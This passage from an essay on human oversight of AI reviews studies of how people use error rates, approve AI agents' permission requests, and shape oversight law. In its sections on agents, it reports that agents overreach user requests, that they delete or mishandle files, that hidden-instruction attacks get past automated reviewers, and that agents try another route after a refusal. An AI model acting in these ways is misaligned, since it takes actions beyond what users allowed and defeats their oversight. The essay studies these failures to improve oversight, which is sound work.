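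The trial supports using AI to decide where people should direct their attention. The *AutoAnalysis* results also support this, since combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. However, the trial did not measure how often radiologists caught the software's mistakes, and nobody tested whether knowing its error rate helped.

### Generative AI that makes mistakes

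People respond only weakly to a generative AI tool's error rate. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by a tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The tool failed once, three times or five times, and participants then saw a summary that included the percentage of errors. For each new diagram, they bid for the chance to use the tool and earn $0.50 if it succeeded. The rules made it best to bid what they thought that chance was worth.

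| Failures in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of the chance if the tool kept failing at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

Bids fell by six cents, although the value of the chance fell by 20 cents. Participants may also have doubted their own skill, because they had to write the prompts themselves. But even if they expected only 60% of their prompts to be good enough, their bids should have fallen by 12 cents, from $0.27 to $0.15. They undervalued the best tool more than the others. The experiment measured how willing people were to use the tool and didn't test whether they could spot a bad diagram.

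Explanations can increase reliance without helping people find errors. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time, and some also saw its written reasons. People who saw neutrally worded reasons followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and accuracy did not change.

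This result also weakens Berger's case for combining explanations with feedback, because participants learned after every answer whether it was right. But they made only 20 predictions after the practice round, so a longer session might have helped.

Explanations did help in the earlier study with law school test questions, where people could check the argument for themselves. People can't do that when the AI predicts whether a student passed, because the student's age and study hours aren't enough to tell.

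Other attempts to improve how people rely on AI have had equally mixed results. In the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, such measures helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. But in a 2025 study by Bo, Wan and Anderson, which Marusich and colleagues cite, a disclaimer that stayed on the screen tended to make people's reliance on a language model more appropriate.

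### Approving an AI agent's actions

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, deleting files or sending messages. Many agents ask for permission first, which makes the user a reviewer. A mistaken approval can do immediate damage, unlike a wrong answer that somebody might still correct.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic says users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. As with police matches, that figure means little unless we know how many of the requests should have been denied.

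Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the test measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. An automated check, in which a model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers would have added little as a backup to the automated check. They caught six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands it blocked. They were therefore worse at catching the commands that most needed a second check.

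Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The published figures can't show whether the testers' attention had lapsed or they had adjusted to requests that were nearly always safe.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the test while announcing that the automated check would become the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. The announcement also leaves out how many safe commands the check blocked, and blocking too many would be a nuisance.

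People did much better in a study where bad actions were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Judging from the published figures, people who approved each action separately blocked roughly 60% of those seven, slightly more than an automated reviewer did.

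This fits the idea that people catch more errors when errors are common, but the studies differed in other ways. Yan's participants judged everyday actions, such as spending money or deleting something, while Anthropic's testers had to read commands.

A third group in Yan's study first set a rule for each of four kinds of action: allow it, never allow it or ask each time. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than those who approved each action separately. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the overreach when asked. Setting rules may have made them feel safer, but the study didn't test this.

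Knowing that agents cause problems does not seem to make developers check more closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't. The survey can't show why, but heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

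Permission requests often give people little to check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, approving a short, routine-looking installation command can authorise any code hidden in the file that the command opens. A user who knew how often the agent erred still couldn't tell whether that file was harmless.

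*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. It recommends that approval requests show whether the user can undo the action. It also notes that agents look for another way to proceed after a refusal, so a user who rejects one bad action may soon face a different version of it.

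Some users change how they supervise an AI agent as they gain experience. The Decoder reports Anthropic's finding that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced routine approvals with watching for trouble, which works only if they notice it before the agent does something irreversible.

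### When can an error rate help?

These results suggest five conditions that affect whether telling reviewers an error rate will improve their decisions.

**The reviewer can check the output independently.** Reviewers can use an error rate to decide how much checking is worthwhile, but not as a substitute for checking. Machine-checked mathematical proofs are the extreme case. A mathematician or an AI writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic. If an AI fails 99 times and then produces a proof that passes, the failures make the work take longer, but the proof is as sound as one from an AI that never fails.

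Even when a program checks a formal proof, people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant to prove, which is usually much less work than checking the proof. Few other judgments can be checked this completely. Software tests can reveal faults in code but seldom prove that it has none, and no program can confirm that two photos show the same person.

**Checking is more worthwhile when errors are common.** Suppose one agent action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a developer spends ten seconds on each request and catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did. The developer will catch one dangerous action for every 7,350 requests, or about 20 hours of reviewing. Hearing that only one action in 1,000 is dangerous gives the developer a reason to look less carefully. Reviewing may still be worthwhile if a single mistake could destroy a company's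 data, but then it makes more sense to review only the actions that could do this.

**The reviewer is better than the AI on at least some cases.** Suppose an AI system gets 49 of 50 difficult physics calculations right, and most physicists would get far fewer.

A physicist who disagrees with such a system should usually suspect their own answer first. Telling them that the system errs on 2% of problems could stop them from overruling correct answers, but it won't help them find the one answer in 50 that is wrong. They could still test an answer without solving the whole problem, for example by checking its units or a special case with a known result.

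When people are weaker than the system, they can also get its error rate wrong. Suppose the system gets one of 50 physics problems wrong, and testers mark its answers against solutions written by physicists. If three of those solutions are wrong on problems the system got right, the testers would count four errors and report an error rate of 8% instead of 2%. Reviewers who heard this figure would distrust the system too much.

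**The error rate should come from cases similar to those under review.** An improved version of Anthropic's automated check missed 7% of the attacks in one set of tests. The testers had designed those attacks to find its weak points, and Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use. The problem is worse with generative AI because people use one model for many kinds of work, and it can fail at an easy task after succeeding at a hard one. Its average error rate across all uses may therefore be wrong for each of them.

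A published error rate can go out of date when the AI system changes. In July 2026, a testing company called Trajectory Labs measured how often hidden instructions could trick coding agents into harmful actions. The instructions succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's automated reviewer switched on. When Anthropic published the figure on 7 August, it noted that OpenAI had released a new version of that reviewer the week before, which could change the result.

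An outdated error rate can lead a reviewer to the wrong decision. If a reviewer is right 85% of the time on yes-or-no questions, an AI that is right 90% of the time and makes errors independently of the reviewer will be right in about 61% of their disagreements. A new version that is right 98% of the time would be right in about 90% of them. A reviewer who still relied on the old figure might overrule the new version on evidence that was strong enough only for the old one.

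Measuring the new rate takes time. If testers find three errors in 300 cases, the best estimate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. Someone also has to establish the right answer in all 300 cases, and the next version may arrive only a few months later. Each new version also makes what reviewers have learned from experience out of date.

An organisation that can't meet these conditions may do better to limit the damage an error can cause. Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy, and more than half of the responses were requests for limits on what agents can do, actions people can observe, or changes people can undo. None of these measures requires knowing the error rate.

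### Can a law make people good reviewers?

Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. Green argues that requiring oversight can make things worse, because it makes flawed algorithms seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm the algorithms cause.

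Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the plan, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Under this approach, a police force would have to show that its officers catch wrong matches before it could present their review as a safeguard.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) accept that the evidence is mixed but point to cases in which operators did catch a system's errors. They argue that oversight reduces risk if the person has the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to prevent harm. An error rate provides only part of that knowledge. It doesn't help someone who lacks the authority to stop the system, or whose job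 is too dull for anyone to stay attentive.

Another method makes the reviewer's task more manageable by having the system produce a set of answers instead of one. The set contains the right answer with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it. If it has several, a person chooses among them. In some tasks, this was more accurate than letting people choose from every possible answer. However, nobody reviews the cases where the set contains a single wrong answer, so the method is unsuitable when those errors matter most.

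Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, agrees with Green that people are unreliable overseers and suggests designing institutions on that assumption, as democracies do with politicians. Overseers would have to give reasons for their decisions, serve for limited periods, decide in groups and answer to courts. These measures could expose careless or biased reviewers, but they can't reveal an undetectable error. Laux also cites research showing that people initially trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is involved, but this extra trust is misplaced if the human's review doesn't work.

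Green's position is closer to the critics' than it first appears, because neither side claims that putting a person in charge is enough or that people can never help. The European Union's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, but Laux notes that the original proposal gave little guidance on how to achieve it. Green's demand for evidence would fill that gap, and an agency could produce that evidence by, for example, planting mistakes.

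### Why keep human review anyway?

A reviewer who rarely catches errors may still have other uses, such as accountability. A court can question an officer or a doctor about a decision and hold them responsible for it. But Sterz and colleagues' conditions imply that this is fair only if the person had the power and knowledge to decide differently. It would be unfair to blame someone who had ten seconds to approve a command they couldn't interpret. The organisation that designed the process should answer for what goes wrong.

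Reviewers can also know things that the system doesn't. Anthropic's users approved 97% of individual requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Some of those rejections were probably requests for changes. Still, users know what they want, so they can judge a plan better than a technical command. Wu and colleagues found that developers stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task or changed more than they had asked for. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems their customers use.

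For a face match, a good process would likewise ask the officer for information the software lacks, such as how far away the suspect lives, instead of a second opinion on the faces.

People who appeal a decision about themselves can provide evidence that no reviewer knew about, such as a bank record or a scar. European data protection law gives people some protection from decisions made solely by automated means, and regulators have said that token human involvement does not count as oversight.

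Appeals also raise the proportion of wrong decisions among the cases that people review. Suppose a system gets 100 of 10,000 decisions wrong, and half of the people it wrongs appeal, compared with 2% of the others. Reviewers then see 248 cases, about 20% of them wrong, instead of 10,000 cases with 1% wrong. They can spend about 40 times as long on each case in the same total time. But the other 50 people the system wronged get no review, and people can't challenge an AI's judgment if nobody tells them it played a part. An appeal may also come too late for someone who is already in jail, or whose files an agent has already deleted.
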